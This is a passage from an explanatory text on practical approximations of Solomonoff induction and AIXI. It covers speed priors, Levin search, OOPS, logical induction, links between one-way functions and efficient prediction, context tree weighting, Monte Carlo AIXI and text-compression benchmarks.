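According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the search for proofs takes on the order of P² · 2^P steps, where P is now the maximum length of a proof, and each cycle afterwards takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. To compete with every agent whose program fits in one kilobyte, AIXItl would need more than 10^2,400 times as long per cycle as those agents. AIXItl shows that a computable agent can have a guarantee of this kind, but it is not a practical design.

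### Priors that penalise running time

Levin also defined a measure of complexity that matches his search. Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length, whereas Levin's Kt complexity adds the logarithm of its running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log2(time p takes to print x), over all programs p.

A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time raises the score as much as adding one bit. A 100-bit program that takes about a million steps has a score of 120, and so does a 110-bit program that takes 1,024 steps. A program with a score of 120 finishes in phase 120 of Levin search, so we can compute Kt by running the phases until some program prints x. One eventually will, because some program stores x literally.

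A speed prior does for Kt what the universal prior does for program length. Schmidhuber proposed the original in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant, S_Kt, that is easier to describe:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) / time(p, x) over all programs p that print x.

One speed prior takes the universal prior's sum over programs and divides each program's weight, 2^-length(p), by its running time. Schmidhuber's version, S_Fast, equals the same sum with 2^-length(p) squared, up to a constant factor. Under either prior, all the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most about 1/t.

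Filan and colleagues proved the first bounds on how well such priors predict. The bounds cover environments whose probabilities a computer can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the length of the data). If the environment is also deterministic, the number of errors made by a predictor based on S_Kt grows only like log n. The logarithm comes from the lower weight the prior gives to slow programs. If a program needs n³ steps to print n bits, its weight falls as 1/n³, which adds 3 · log2(n) bits to the log loss. After a million bits, this adds about 60 bits on top of the program's own length.

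The bound for random environments resembles Hutter's for Solomonoff induction. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities has an expected loss of E, the predictor based on S_Kt has an expected loss at most 2D + 2√(ED) higher, but D grows like log n, whereas it stays fixed in Hutter's bound. The proof doesn't work for S_Fast. A program that reproduces n coin flips by copying them from the input tape has to be more than n bits long, and S_Fast counts that length twice. The resulting bound allows about one extra bit of loss per flip, so it is too weak to be useful. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast is actually worse in random environments, but they left the question open.

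S_Fast is much cheaper to compute, however.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time | Order of log n | Order of log n |
| Extra loss in a random environment estimable in polynomial time | No useful bound known | At most order of √(n log n) |
| Computing time, worst case | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
| Computing time when a polynomial-time program generates the data | Polynomial | Exponential |

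Both computing times come from running the phases of Levin search until the unfinished programs can add little weight. After k phases, the missing weight is at most 2^-k for S_Fast, but the bound for S_Kt is only about 2/k because so many long programs might finish quickly. A patternless string of 20 bits has a weight below one in a million, so estimating its weight under S_Kt this way takes over a million phases, and phase one million alone takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

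The polynomial entry for S_Fast leaves out a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the length of the program that generates the data. For a 40-bit program, this factor is about a trillion trillion, compared with about a trillion for Levin search.

Putnam's construction shows that no polynomial-time method can closely approximate S_Kt. If one could, its diagonal sequence would also be computable in polynomial time. A predictor based on the method would get every bit of that sequence wrong, but the error bound allows only about log n errors. Filan and colleagues use a similar argument for S_Fast. They also describe a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk that gives up some generality for speed. If a time limit and a limit on how much of its description a model may use are both fixed in advance, a polynomial-time predictor can work for every model within those limits.

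A speed prior may never learn a process that is simple but slow. For example, suppose a 50-bit program's total running time quadruples with every bit it prints. After 1,000 bits, S_Kt gives it a weight of 2^-2,050. If a 20-bit program can copy bits from the input tape in about one step each, then copying the same 1,000 bits has a much higher weight, about 2^-1,030, and the gap keeps growing. Copying fits any continuation equally well, so the speed prior has no guarantee of doing better than coin flipping on this sequence, while Solomonoff induction would make about 50 mistakes at most.

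In practice this is a small loss, since nobody could run the slow program anyway. The penalty is also mild for ordinary programs, because it is only 40 bits for a trillion steps. Some alignment researchers hope that penalizing running time would make a predictor safer, but that is a separate question from how well it predicts. A fast program can still be hard to find. For example, cryptographers design generators that run quickly, but nobody can identify them from their output without the key.

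### Making the search shorter with experience

The factor 2^L depends on the solution's length in bits, which experience can reduce. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) traces this idea to a paper Solomonoff wrote in the mid-1980s. Suppose a new problem needs a 40-bit program, but 25 of those bits are a subroutine that also appeared in the solution to an old problem. If the language now has an 8-bit name for the subroutine, the program shrinks to 23 bits. The search that took 13 days in the first table would then take about 8 seconds.

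An obvious way to do this is to raise the probability of whatever has worked before. Schmidhuber and his colleagues tried this in the 1990s, but he later noted that changes that suit one problem may slow down the search for a solution to the next. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, limits this slowdown. When OOPS solves a problem, it stores the program permanently. For each new problem, it spends half its time on programs that extend the most recent successful one. It spends the other half on new programs, which can call any stored program, or copy and edit it. If the stored programs are no help, the search takes only about twice as long as it would have without them.

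Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n - 1 moves, but a short recursive program can generate it for any n. OOPS built programs from a set of 71 instructions and ran on a personal computer at one to two million steps per second. It couldn't solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week.

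Schmidhuber then started OOPS on an easier problem, writing n 1s followed by n 2s, and added two instructions for it. OOPS found a general recursive solution in about a third of a day. It then took only a few days to find a ten-instruction program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks, and it ran the program for every number up to 30. The program's first three instructions raise the probability of the instructions used in the earlier solution, and the other seven do the recursion. Schmidhuber calculates that the whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^-11, whereas the seven essential instructions alone would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^-14 without the earlier solution. The saving is about 11 bits, and he estimates that the search was roughly a thousand times faster.

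This is a real example of learning to search faster, but Schmidhuber gave OOPS a lot of help. He chose the easier problem, supplied instructions for moving disks and swapping pegs, and raised the starting probabilities of several instructions he expected to be useful. He points out that if the language had contained only the seven instructions the solution needed, OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour without training. OOPS can't invent its own easier problems, and working through a badly chosen sequence of them can take longer than starting with the hard problem.

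Better hardware doesn't help much either. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit of computation, might take a minute to find a solution that needs 200 bits of new code and 10^20 steps of running time. Similar solutions that need 300 bits would remain out of reach for centuries. Any larger improvement has to come from information already stored in the system.

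Achille and Soatto make this the definition of learning for problems with checkable answers. A solver with unlimited time needs no training at all, since it can try every possible answer until one passes. Training can only save time, and they prove that the largest possible saving is

log2(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where h is the solution, D is the training data, and I(h : D) is their algorithmic mutual information, which is roughly how many bits shorter the description of h becomes when D is available. In the subroutine example the data saves 17 bits, so the search is 2^17, or about 131,000, times faster. This is a form of amortisation, which means paying for inference once, in training, so that later answers are cheap.

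They conclude that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the data and the tasks. A model can therefore learn little from a simple process, and nothing from data drawn from the universal prior itself, because that prior has a very short description. They also warn that a model with ever more computing power and no penalty for using it can become a "savant" that finds answers by brute force without learning anything reusable, and they recommend measuring success per unit of time instead of accuracy alone.

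Achille and Soatto apply the theory to language models that reason step by step, which they treat as random processes instead of Turing machines. But the equation describes the best possible solver and doesn't show that ordinary training comes close to it, and no one can compute I(h : D) to find out. The theory also leaves out tasks where the solver has to learn what counts as a correct answer, which include most prediction tasks.

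### Estimating what a program will do before it finishes

All of these methods give a program no credit until it produces some output, but a person can often judge a program without running it. For example, someone who reads a program that searches for an even prime number greater than 2 can be sure it will never find one.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum before doing any calculation. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, propose a weaker standard that a computer can meet.

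"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it's false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. The sentences can be about programs, such as "this program outputs 0 on input 7". Each day a separate process publishes some newly proven theorems, and the market sets new prices. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on the day's prices and the price history.

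A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50, and it then gains 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices. If there is a proof that either A or B is true, and A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are certain to be worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one is true.

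The logical induction criterion is that no trader whose strategy takes polynomial time to compute can exploit the market. Anything such a trader could profit from, the prices must eventually take into account. Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of properties from this:

- If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
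- If an efficient method generates a series of programs that all halt, the market learns to give each one a probability near 1 of halting, often long before anyone could run it to the end.
- For programs that never halt, the market may never become certain of this, but it learns not to expect them to halt within any computable time limit.
- In the limit of unlimited time, the prices dominate the universal prior in the sense used in the proof of Solomonoff's bound, so they predict at least as well up to a constant loss.

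Each day's prices are computable, but the prices they settle on are only limit-computable, like the predictions of Solomonoff induction.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build such a market. The construction has three parts.

1. Give each trader several fixed budgets, and scale down its trades so that it can never lose more than the budget it is using.
2. Combine the traders into one large trader, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(-k-b). On day n, include only the first n traders.
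3. Find prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars that day, regardless of which sentences turn out to be true. Over all days its gains then add up to less than $1, so neither it nor any trader inside it can exploit the market.

Suitable prices always exist because the rules require trades to change continuously with prices. Without this rule, a trader would always profit from the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" by buying at any price under 50 cents and selling at any other price. If its trades must change continuously, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can set that price. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, extends this to many sentences at once.

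The theorem gives no method for finding the prices, so the algorithm tries every possible set of prices in turn. For 100 sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are more than 10^200 sets. To enforce the budgets, the algorithm also has to consider every combination of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far, and 100 sentences can have up to 2^100 of these.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" and acknowledge that they have only poor bounds on how soon its guarantees take effect. Program length is a problem here too. If the traders are listed from shorter programs to longer ones, a trader that needs 40 bits of code is around number one trillion, so it doesn't enter the market until about day one trillion.

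## Whether a fast universal predictor could exist

Program search takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the program it has to find. A better algorithm, or an AI system far more capable than today's, might avoid this exponential growth. Whether any efficient method could do so for every simple process is almost the same question as whether secure encryption is possible.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks like coin flips. Suppose a generator has 4,000 bits of code and a secret 128-bit seed, and prints a million bits. The code and seed together make a 4,128-bit program, so Solomonoff induction makes at most about 4,128 mistakes on the output, compared with about 500,000 for random guessing.

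A predictor that already had the code would only need to find the seed. It could start with all 2^128 seeds and discard any that disagree with the data. Each new bit eliminates about half of the remaining seeds, so after 140 bits almost certainly only the right one is left, and the predictor can get every later bit right. But a machine that checked 10^18 seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to check them all. Levin noted in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that such a string can't be random in Kolmogorov's sense, but that testing this takes an unrealistic amount of time.

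Cryptographers call a pseudorandom generator secure if no polynomial-time test, even one that uses randomness, can tell its output from coin flips noticeably better than chance. Suppose a fast predictor guessed 51% of the generator's bits correctly, or about 510,000 out of a million. On real coin flips it would get about 500,000, and almost never more than a few thousand away from that. Counting the correct guesses would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. So if the generator is secure, no polynomial-time predictor can do this well, whether it is a hand-written program or a neural network, provided that its running time includes any training.

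### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. If we choose an input at random and reveal only the output, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because multiplication is quick but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes.

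This is an example of average-case hardness, meaning the problem is hard on inputs drawn from a specified distribution. Worst-case hardness requires only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, which might be extremely rare. A cipher that was secure for only one key in a billion would be useless, so cryptography needs problems that are hard on average.

Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues showed how to build a secure pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient solution. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist because many people have tried to invert the candidates and failed.

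### Predicting by running programs backwards

*No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) examines what we could predict if one-way functions did not exist. It uses a time-limited version of the universal prior, M_T(x), the probability that a random input tape makes the universal machine print x within T steps.

The universal machine is a function from input tapes to outputs, and it is easy to compute for T steps. If we could invert it, we could estimate M_T(x) like this.

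1. Choose a random set of 2^k tapes, using a simple formula so that nobody has to list them.
2. Ask the inverter for a tape in the set that makes the machine print x.
3. Start with k = 0 and raise it until the inverter succeeds.

Suppose M_T(x) is 2^-20. A set of 2^10 tapes has less than one chance in a thousand of containing a suitable tape, while a set of 2^25 contains 32 on average. The inverter will therefore first succeed when k is near 20. Impagliazzo and Levin state that this value of k is within 3 of the right answer for at least two thirds of the random choices, and that a more careful version can bring the estimate within any chosen margin. Dividing M_T(x1) by M_T(x) then gives a probability that the next bit is 1.

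*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) uses a more recent definition that makes the link between prediction and inversion clearer. Given a program's output, the predictor has to find coin flips that could have produced it, choosing among the possibilities with nearly the right probabilities. It can then run the program forward with those coin flips to predict what comes next.

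Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that if no one-way functions exist, an efficient algorithm can estimate M_T with a small chance of failure. This holds for data from any unknown source that a program could simulate within T steps, including sources that are random or change over time. The algorithm must be given T. Conversely, if one-way functions exist, we can use them to build sources that no efficient algorithm can predict.

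Even without cryptography, this method might be slow for complicated sources. About one random tape in a million begins with a particular 20-bit program, so an inverter that fails on only one tape in a million could fail on everything that program prints. For a source of s bits, the inverter might need a failure rate below 2^-s, and the time to achieve this can grow exponentially with s. The source is fixed in the theorem, so this factor counts as a constant, like the 2^L in Levin search.

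### Measuring how compressible a string is

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a similar link with compression. They studied time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Unlike Levin's Kt, it sets a fixed time limit, where t is a polynomial in the length of x.

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t, is "mildly hard on average", meaning there is some polynomial p for which every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings, once n is large enough. If p(n) is n², for example, K^t could still count as hard even if an algorithm got it right for all but one in a million 1,000-bit strings.

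This is surprising because K^t is easy to approximate for random strings. Almost no random string can be shortened by more than a few bits, so answering "1,000" for every 1,000-bit string is almost always nearly right. Liu and Pass showed that an efficient algorithm that stayed within a similar margin of error just slightly more often could break every candidate one-way function.

One half of their proof builds a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. To find K^t(x), we try to invert this function on (1, x), then (2, x), and so on. The first ℓ that works is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. So if nobody can compute K^t reliably, this function must be hard to invert. It is only a weak one-way function, but a standard construction can strengthen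 it.

The other half starts from a pseudorandom generator. Unlike random strings, its outputs have short descriptions, so measuring K^t should distinguish the two. But an algorithm that is right about nearly all strings could still be wrong about every output, because these outputs are so rare. For example, a generator that stretches 128 bits to 1,000 can produce at most 2^-872 of the 1,000-bit strings. Liu and Pass avoided this problem with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses very little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that a reliable algorithm can't be wrong about all of them.

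The equivalence also applies to finding the shortest program. But it covers only uniformly random strings, which are nothing like most data people want to predict. Later results come closer to that data. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), Ilango, Ren and Santhanam found a similar equivalence for approximating Kolmogorov complexity on strings from sources that a computer can sample efficiently.

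### From compression back to prediction

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys this field and describes a theorem that is closer to a practical Solomonoff predictor. The theorem assumes an efficient algorithm that estimates the complexity of every string x of length n as a value between K(x) and K^t(x) plus a small multiple of log n. This is a stronger assumption than Impagliazzo and Levin's because the algorithm has to work on every string.

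An efficient predictor therefore exists for any source that an s-bit program can simulate in t steps. Its running time is polynomial in both s and t, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the complexity of the source. But the predictor may need a lot of data. For its predictions to be within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions, the theorem requires about s/(ε⁶δ⁵) bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is 10^14 bits, or about 12 terabytes. Solomonoff induction needs about s/(ε²δ) bits, which is one million in this example. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

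The predictor saves time by splitting the history into blocks. Earlier methods condition on the whole history, and can take time exponential in its "computational depth", which is roughly how many bits longer its shortest description gets when programs have a time limit. That depth can be on the order of s bits. The new method gives programs all the earlier blocks as input that doesn't count toward their length, and conditions only on the data so far in the current block. The depths of the blocks average about log t, so time exponential in a block's depth is usually polynomial in t.

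This is similar to the read-only tape in Ebtekar and colleagues' work, and starting afresh carries a similar penalty. Each block can add about log t bits of log loss, so the blocks have to be long enough to keep the added loss per symbol small, but short enough to keep the depth low.

The assumption is false if cryptography is secure. Goldberg and colleagues also describe five "learning paradises", which are increasingly modest goals for a general-purpose learner, and show that none of them is achievable if one-way functions exist. The strongest is efficient prediction of sequences from any source that a short, fast program can simulate. In the weakest, the learner sees labelled examples of an unknown function that a small circuit can compute, and has to predict the label of a new example slightly better than by guessing. It may fail on some functions, as long as it beats guessing on average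 for every efficient way of choosing the functions and examples.

Even this is impossible if one-way functions exist, because cryptographers can use one to build a family of functions that each depend on a secret key and look random to any fast algorithm without it. On a truly random function, earlier labels give no information about a new one. A fast learner that beat chance on the keyed functions would therefore distinguish them from random ones, which would break the cryptography. The learner would fail even if it had the code for the whole family, because it would still lack the key.

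### Which processes are actually hard?

None of this proves that a fast universal predictor is impossible, because one-way functions might not exist. *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* admits that nobody knows which difficulties in inverting functions and extrapolating data are intrinsic and which just reflect our ignorance. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't establish whether a particular generator with a 128-bit seed is secure.

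If one-way functions exist, every efficient predictor fails on some simple process, though it may still do very well on the processes people care about. Goldberg and colleagues similarly note that the success of machine learning doesn't contradict the theorems, because nobody has shown that practical methods can learn every small circuit. Some restricted classes of circuits are provably easier to learn. For example, a reasonably fast algorithm can learn circuits that have a fixed number of layers and can count modulo a prime, if the learner may choose its own examples.

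A process that one efficient method predicts easily can be too hard for another. For example, parity (whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of 1s) is hard to learn by gradient descent. The theorems cover only processes that no efficient method can predict, and they apply much more directly to some familiar kinds of data than to others.

Encrypted traffic is the clearest case. The body of a well-encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, so an efficient predictor should give each bit a probability of one half. Solomonoff induction could eventually do much better, since the key is short and the unencrypted messages have patterns. The sizes and timing of the packets often remain visible, though, and may be quite predictable. Failing on the encrypted part puts a designer at no disadvantage to rivals, because nobody else without the key could build a better predictor.

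Source code is mostly easy in this sense. Programmers reuse names, follow conventions and write for other people to read, so earlier lines reveal a lot about later ones. But a file can still contain hard passages, such as a 2,048-bit product of two random primes of equal length, followed by the primes themselves. A predictor that can't factor the product on its own loses about 500 bits on the first half of the first prime. It can then quickly compute the rest of that prime using a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996, and find the second prime by division. Solomonoff induction loses little more than the length of a factoring program. In a file of several million bits, though, the predictor's extra loss hardly affects its average.

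**Mathematical conjectures** are harder to classify. If one-way functions exist, anyone can produce true statements whose proofs are short but infeasible to find. They can run a pseudorandom generator on a secret seed, publish the output, and assert that some seed produces it, with the secret seed as the proof. But whoever poses such a problem already knows the answer. Impagliazzo and Levin distinguish problems that are hard for someone else from problems that are hard for oneself, and open conjectures are hard even for the people who pose them. Mathematicians also don't draw conjectures from a known distribution, so average-case results don't apply to them directly. For a single conjecture, either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. It therefore only makes sense to ask whether prediction is efficient for a large family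 of conjectures, and the answer depends on how we choose the family.

**Weather** is hard to predict for a different reason. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they ruin a forecast, and no amount of computing can recover details that the instruments never recorded. Solomonoff induction has the same limit, since it can only converge on the true probabilities given the data. Working out the current state of the atmosphere from scattered measurements is a kind of inversion problem, but an approximate answer is still useful. Two simulations that start from slightly different states stay close for days, whereas changing one bit of a pseudorandom generator's seed produces an unrelated string. Weather may contain patterns that take too much computation to find, but the theorems are no reason to expect them.

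## Averaging exactly over a smaller class of models

Program search is slow partly because one program's output reveals little about another's, so a computer has to run them separately. In some narrower classes, the models share so many parts that a computer can average over all of them exactly, even when there are far too many to list. It doesn't have to wait for estimates to settle. The result is still a Bayesian mixture, so its total log loss can exceed that of any model in the class by only a fixed number of bits. This guarantee is of little use when every model in the class predicts badly.

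The best-known method of this kind is context tree weighting (CTW), which *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) introduced for data compression.

### Context trees

The models in CTW assume that the probability of the next bit depends only on the last few bits, called the context. How many bits matter can depend on what those bits are. For example, after a 1, the next bit might have a 90% chance of being 0, whatever came before the 1. After a 0, the chance might also depend on the bit before it, so that the next bit has a 50% chance of being 0 after 00 and a 20% chance after 10.

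We can draw this model as a tree. It branches first on the last bit, then on the bit before that, and each leaf has its own biased coin. The example has three leaves, for the contexts 1, 00 and 10. We choose a maximum depth D, but we don't know the shape of the tree or the biases of its coins.

A tree of depth at most 1 is either a single leaf, which ignores the past, or a pair of leaves, one for each value of the last bit. With a larger maximum depth, a tree is either a single leaf or two smaller trees joined at the root, so raising the maximum by 1 squares the number of possible trees and adds one. There are 2 trees at maximum depth 1, then 5, 26, 677 and 458,330, and about 210 billion at depth 6. At depth 16, the number has more than 11,000 digits.

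### The estimate at each leaf

CTW learns the bias of each coin with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, or KT estimator. If a context has come up n times and a 1 followed it s times, the estimated probability of another 1 is

(s + ½) / (n + 1).

This is close to Laplace's rule, (s+1)/(n+2). Both rules average over all possible biases, but the KT estimator gives more prior weight to biases near 0 and 1, which helps when a context nearly always leads to the same bit. On a run of a million zeros, the KT estimator loses about 11 bits and Laplace's rule about 20. On any sequence of n bits, the KT estimator loses at most ½·log2(n) + 1 bits more than the best fixed bias chosen in hindsight.

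### Stopping or splitting

For each context s, let P_e(s) be the probability that the KT estimator gives to all the bits that have followed s so far. CTW then calculates a second number, P_w(s). At the maximum depth, P_w(s) equals P_e(s). Everywhere else,

P_w(s) = ½ · P_e(s) + ½ · P_w(0s) · P_w(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the contexts that go one bit further back. The first term stands for stopping here, with one coin for everything that follows s. The second term stands for splitting further, with a separate model for each value of the earlier bit. At the root, P_w is the probability of the whole sequence, and the ratio between its values after and before a new bit is the predicted probability of that bit.

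Suppose D = 1 and the string is 010101, preceded by a 1 so that the first bit has a context too. The single-leaf tree uses one coin for all six bits, while the two-leaf tree uses one for bits that follow a 0 and another for bits that follow a 1.

| Data so far | Probability with one leaf | Probability with two leaves | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 010 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3 |
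| 0101 | 3/128 | 9/64 | 6 |
| 01010 | 3/256 | 15/128 | 10 |
| 010101 | 5/1024 | 25/256 | 20 |

In the last row, each of the two coins has produced the same bit three times. The KT estimates for each coin's bits were 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, which multiply to 5/16, so the two coins together give (5/16)², or 25/256. The value at the root is the average of 5/1024 and 25/256, which is 105/2048.

Because the last bit was a 1, the two-leaf tree gives a probability of 7/8 that the next bit is 0, while the single leaf gives 1/2. Weighted 20 to 1, these average to 6/7, or about 86%. CTW needs only one bit of context to learn an alternating sequence, while Laplace's rule never gets better at predicting one.

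With D = 2, the branch after 0 can stop or split, and so can the branch after 1. Multiplying the two branches' totals covers all four combinations at once, and the fifth tree is the one that stops at the root. This works at any depth because the bits that follow a 0 and the bits that follow a 1 are separate data, so a choice in one branch doesn't affect the probabilities in the other. Multiplying out the whole formula would give exactly one term for each tree.

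A new bit changes the counts only for the D + 1 contexts that match the most recent bits. At depth 16, CTW updates 17 nodes per bit instead of adding up more than 10^11000 terms. Willems and colleagues note that total computing time and storage both grow linearly with the length of the data.

The formula also determines the prior. Each decision to stop or split halves a tree's weight, but nodes at the maximum depth D involve no decision. If D is greater than 2, the three-leaf tree above involves two splits and three stops, so its prior weight is 2^-5, or 1/32. Small trees therefore get more weight than large ones, much as short programs do under the universal prior.

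Willems and colleagues proved a bound on how many more bits CTW uses than the ideal code for any given tree. The bound has one term for the tree's shape, one for its biases and one for arithmetic coding, and it holds for data of any length, not just in the limit. Consider a tree with eight leaves, none of them at the maximum depth, and a million bits of data. The shape adds 15 bits, the biases at most 76 and the coding 2, so CTW uses at most 93 bits more than someone would need who knew the tree and the best biases from the start. The total matches a lower bound that Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984, so there is little room for improvement within this class.

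### Monte Carlo AIXI

CTW made it possible to build a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer, whereas AIXItl would take far too long to run on one. Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) described the agent in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which appeared in a journal in 2011. A shorter paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), presents it as the first practical agent based on the theory.

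The agent replaces the two parts of AIXI that take too much computation. It predicts with CTW instead of the universal prior. It encodes its actions, observations and rewards as bits, and uses a separate context tree to predict each bit of the observation and reward. The contexts include its own actions, but it doesn't predict them.

Planning is the other part that takes a lot of computation. In the version of Pac-Man used, the agent has 4 possible actions and 2^16 possible observations at each step, so an exact plan for just four steps would have to consider up to 2^72 futures, even before counting rewards. The agent instead samples some of these futures using Monte Carlo tree search.

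1. Choose an action, favouring those that have earned high rewards in earlier simulations and those that few simulations have tried.
2. Draw an observation and a reward at random from CTW's predictions, and add them to an imagined history.
3. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps, choosing actions at random after leaving the part of the search tree that earlier simulations built.
4. Update the average reward of the actions along the path, remove the imagined history, and start the next simulation.

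After hundreds or thousands of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on a set of small problems without telling it any of the rules. Some were mazes, which it had to navigate with very limited observations. In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for unreliable clues before opening one. The agent also played noughts and crosses against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards. It reached optimal or nearly optimal play on these problems, but only after tens of thousands of steps on the mazes and Tiger, around half a million on noughts and crosses, and several million on Kuhn poker.

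Pac-Man was much harder. The agent observed only 16 bits at a time, which covered the walls around it, any ghosts or food in a straight line from it, whether food was nearby, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its scores were still rising with more experience and more simulations.

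These results show that one program can learn several different games from scratch, though all but one were tiny. In Pac-Man, the context trees covered only the last few steps, so no tree in the class could represent a map of the maze or keep track of which corridors the agent had already cleared.

Later work mostly tried to widen the class while still averaging exactly. *Bayesian Learning of Recursively Factored Environments* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2013) averages over many ways of dividing a screen into regions, with a separate model for each region, and tests this on 20 Atari games. In the same year, DeepMind researchers trained neural networks to play Atari games directly from the screen, and most research on game-playing agents then took that approach. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) presents a method that describes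 the agent's history with logical formulas, selects a useful subset of them, and applies a form of CTW to the result. The method was tested on controlling an epidemic in a large contact network. Other recent agents combine AIXI-style planning with language models.

### Compressors that mix many models

CTW's guarantee compares it with the best context tree, which may not predict English text very well. In the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney, who wrote the influential PAQ compressors, ranks programs by the combined size of the decompressor and the compressed enwik9 file, which is the first billion bytes of a 2006 English Wikipedia dump. These results are from the March 2026 edition.

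| Program | Main method | Memory (MB) | Total size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Replacing repeated strings | 1.6 | 322.6 |
| bzip2 | Sorting bytes by context | 8 | 254.0 |
| CTW | Context tree weighting | 144 | 212.0 |
| CTXf | Prediction by partial matching | 78 | 191.1 |
| fx2-cmix | Context mixing | 8,811 | 110.4 |

Prediction by partial matching, which dates from 1984, counts the characters that have followed each recent context and falls back to shorter contexts when it has too little data. It has no guarantee as neat as CTW's, yet CTXf, which uses this method, produced a file 10% smaller than the CTW program did, with about half the memory. CTW has difficulty with text partly because text contains a huge number of contexts, most of them rare, and the KT estimator gives cautious probabilities in rare contexts. If the letter q has appeared once, followed by u, the estimator gives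 each of the eight bits of another u a probability of 3/4, so the whole letter gets a probability of only 10%.

The leading compressors have given up exact Bayesian averaging. They run many models side by side, and the models can be of different kinds. A Bayesian mixture isn't a very good way to combine them, because it ends up putting nearly all its weight on one model. If two models start with equal weights and one encodes the data in 20 fewer bits, it gets about a million times the weight of the other, and over a billion bytes the gaps are far larger. But the model with the best overall record might be the worst one for tables or dates.

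Context mixing, the method behind PAQ, converts each model's probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), multiplies the log-odds by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum back into a probability. After each bit, the program changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the log loss. It can keep different sets of weights for different situations. The combined prediction can be more confident than any single model's prediction. If two models each give a 1 a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and both weights are 1, the combined odds are 81 to 1, or about 98.8%. This is right if the models rely on independent evidence and the starting odds were even. If they rely on the same evidence, the combined prediction is overconfident, and the weights should fall as the errors accumulate.

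fx2-cmix belongs to this family. It builds on cmix, which, as Knoll explains in *CMIX*, aims for the smallest possible files at a high cost in time and memory.

### The Hutter Prize

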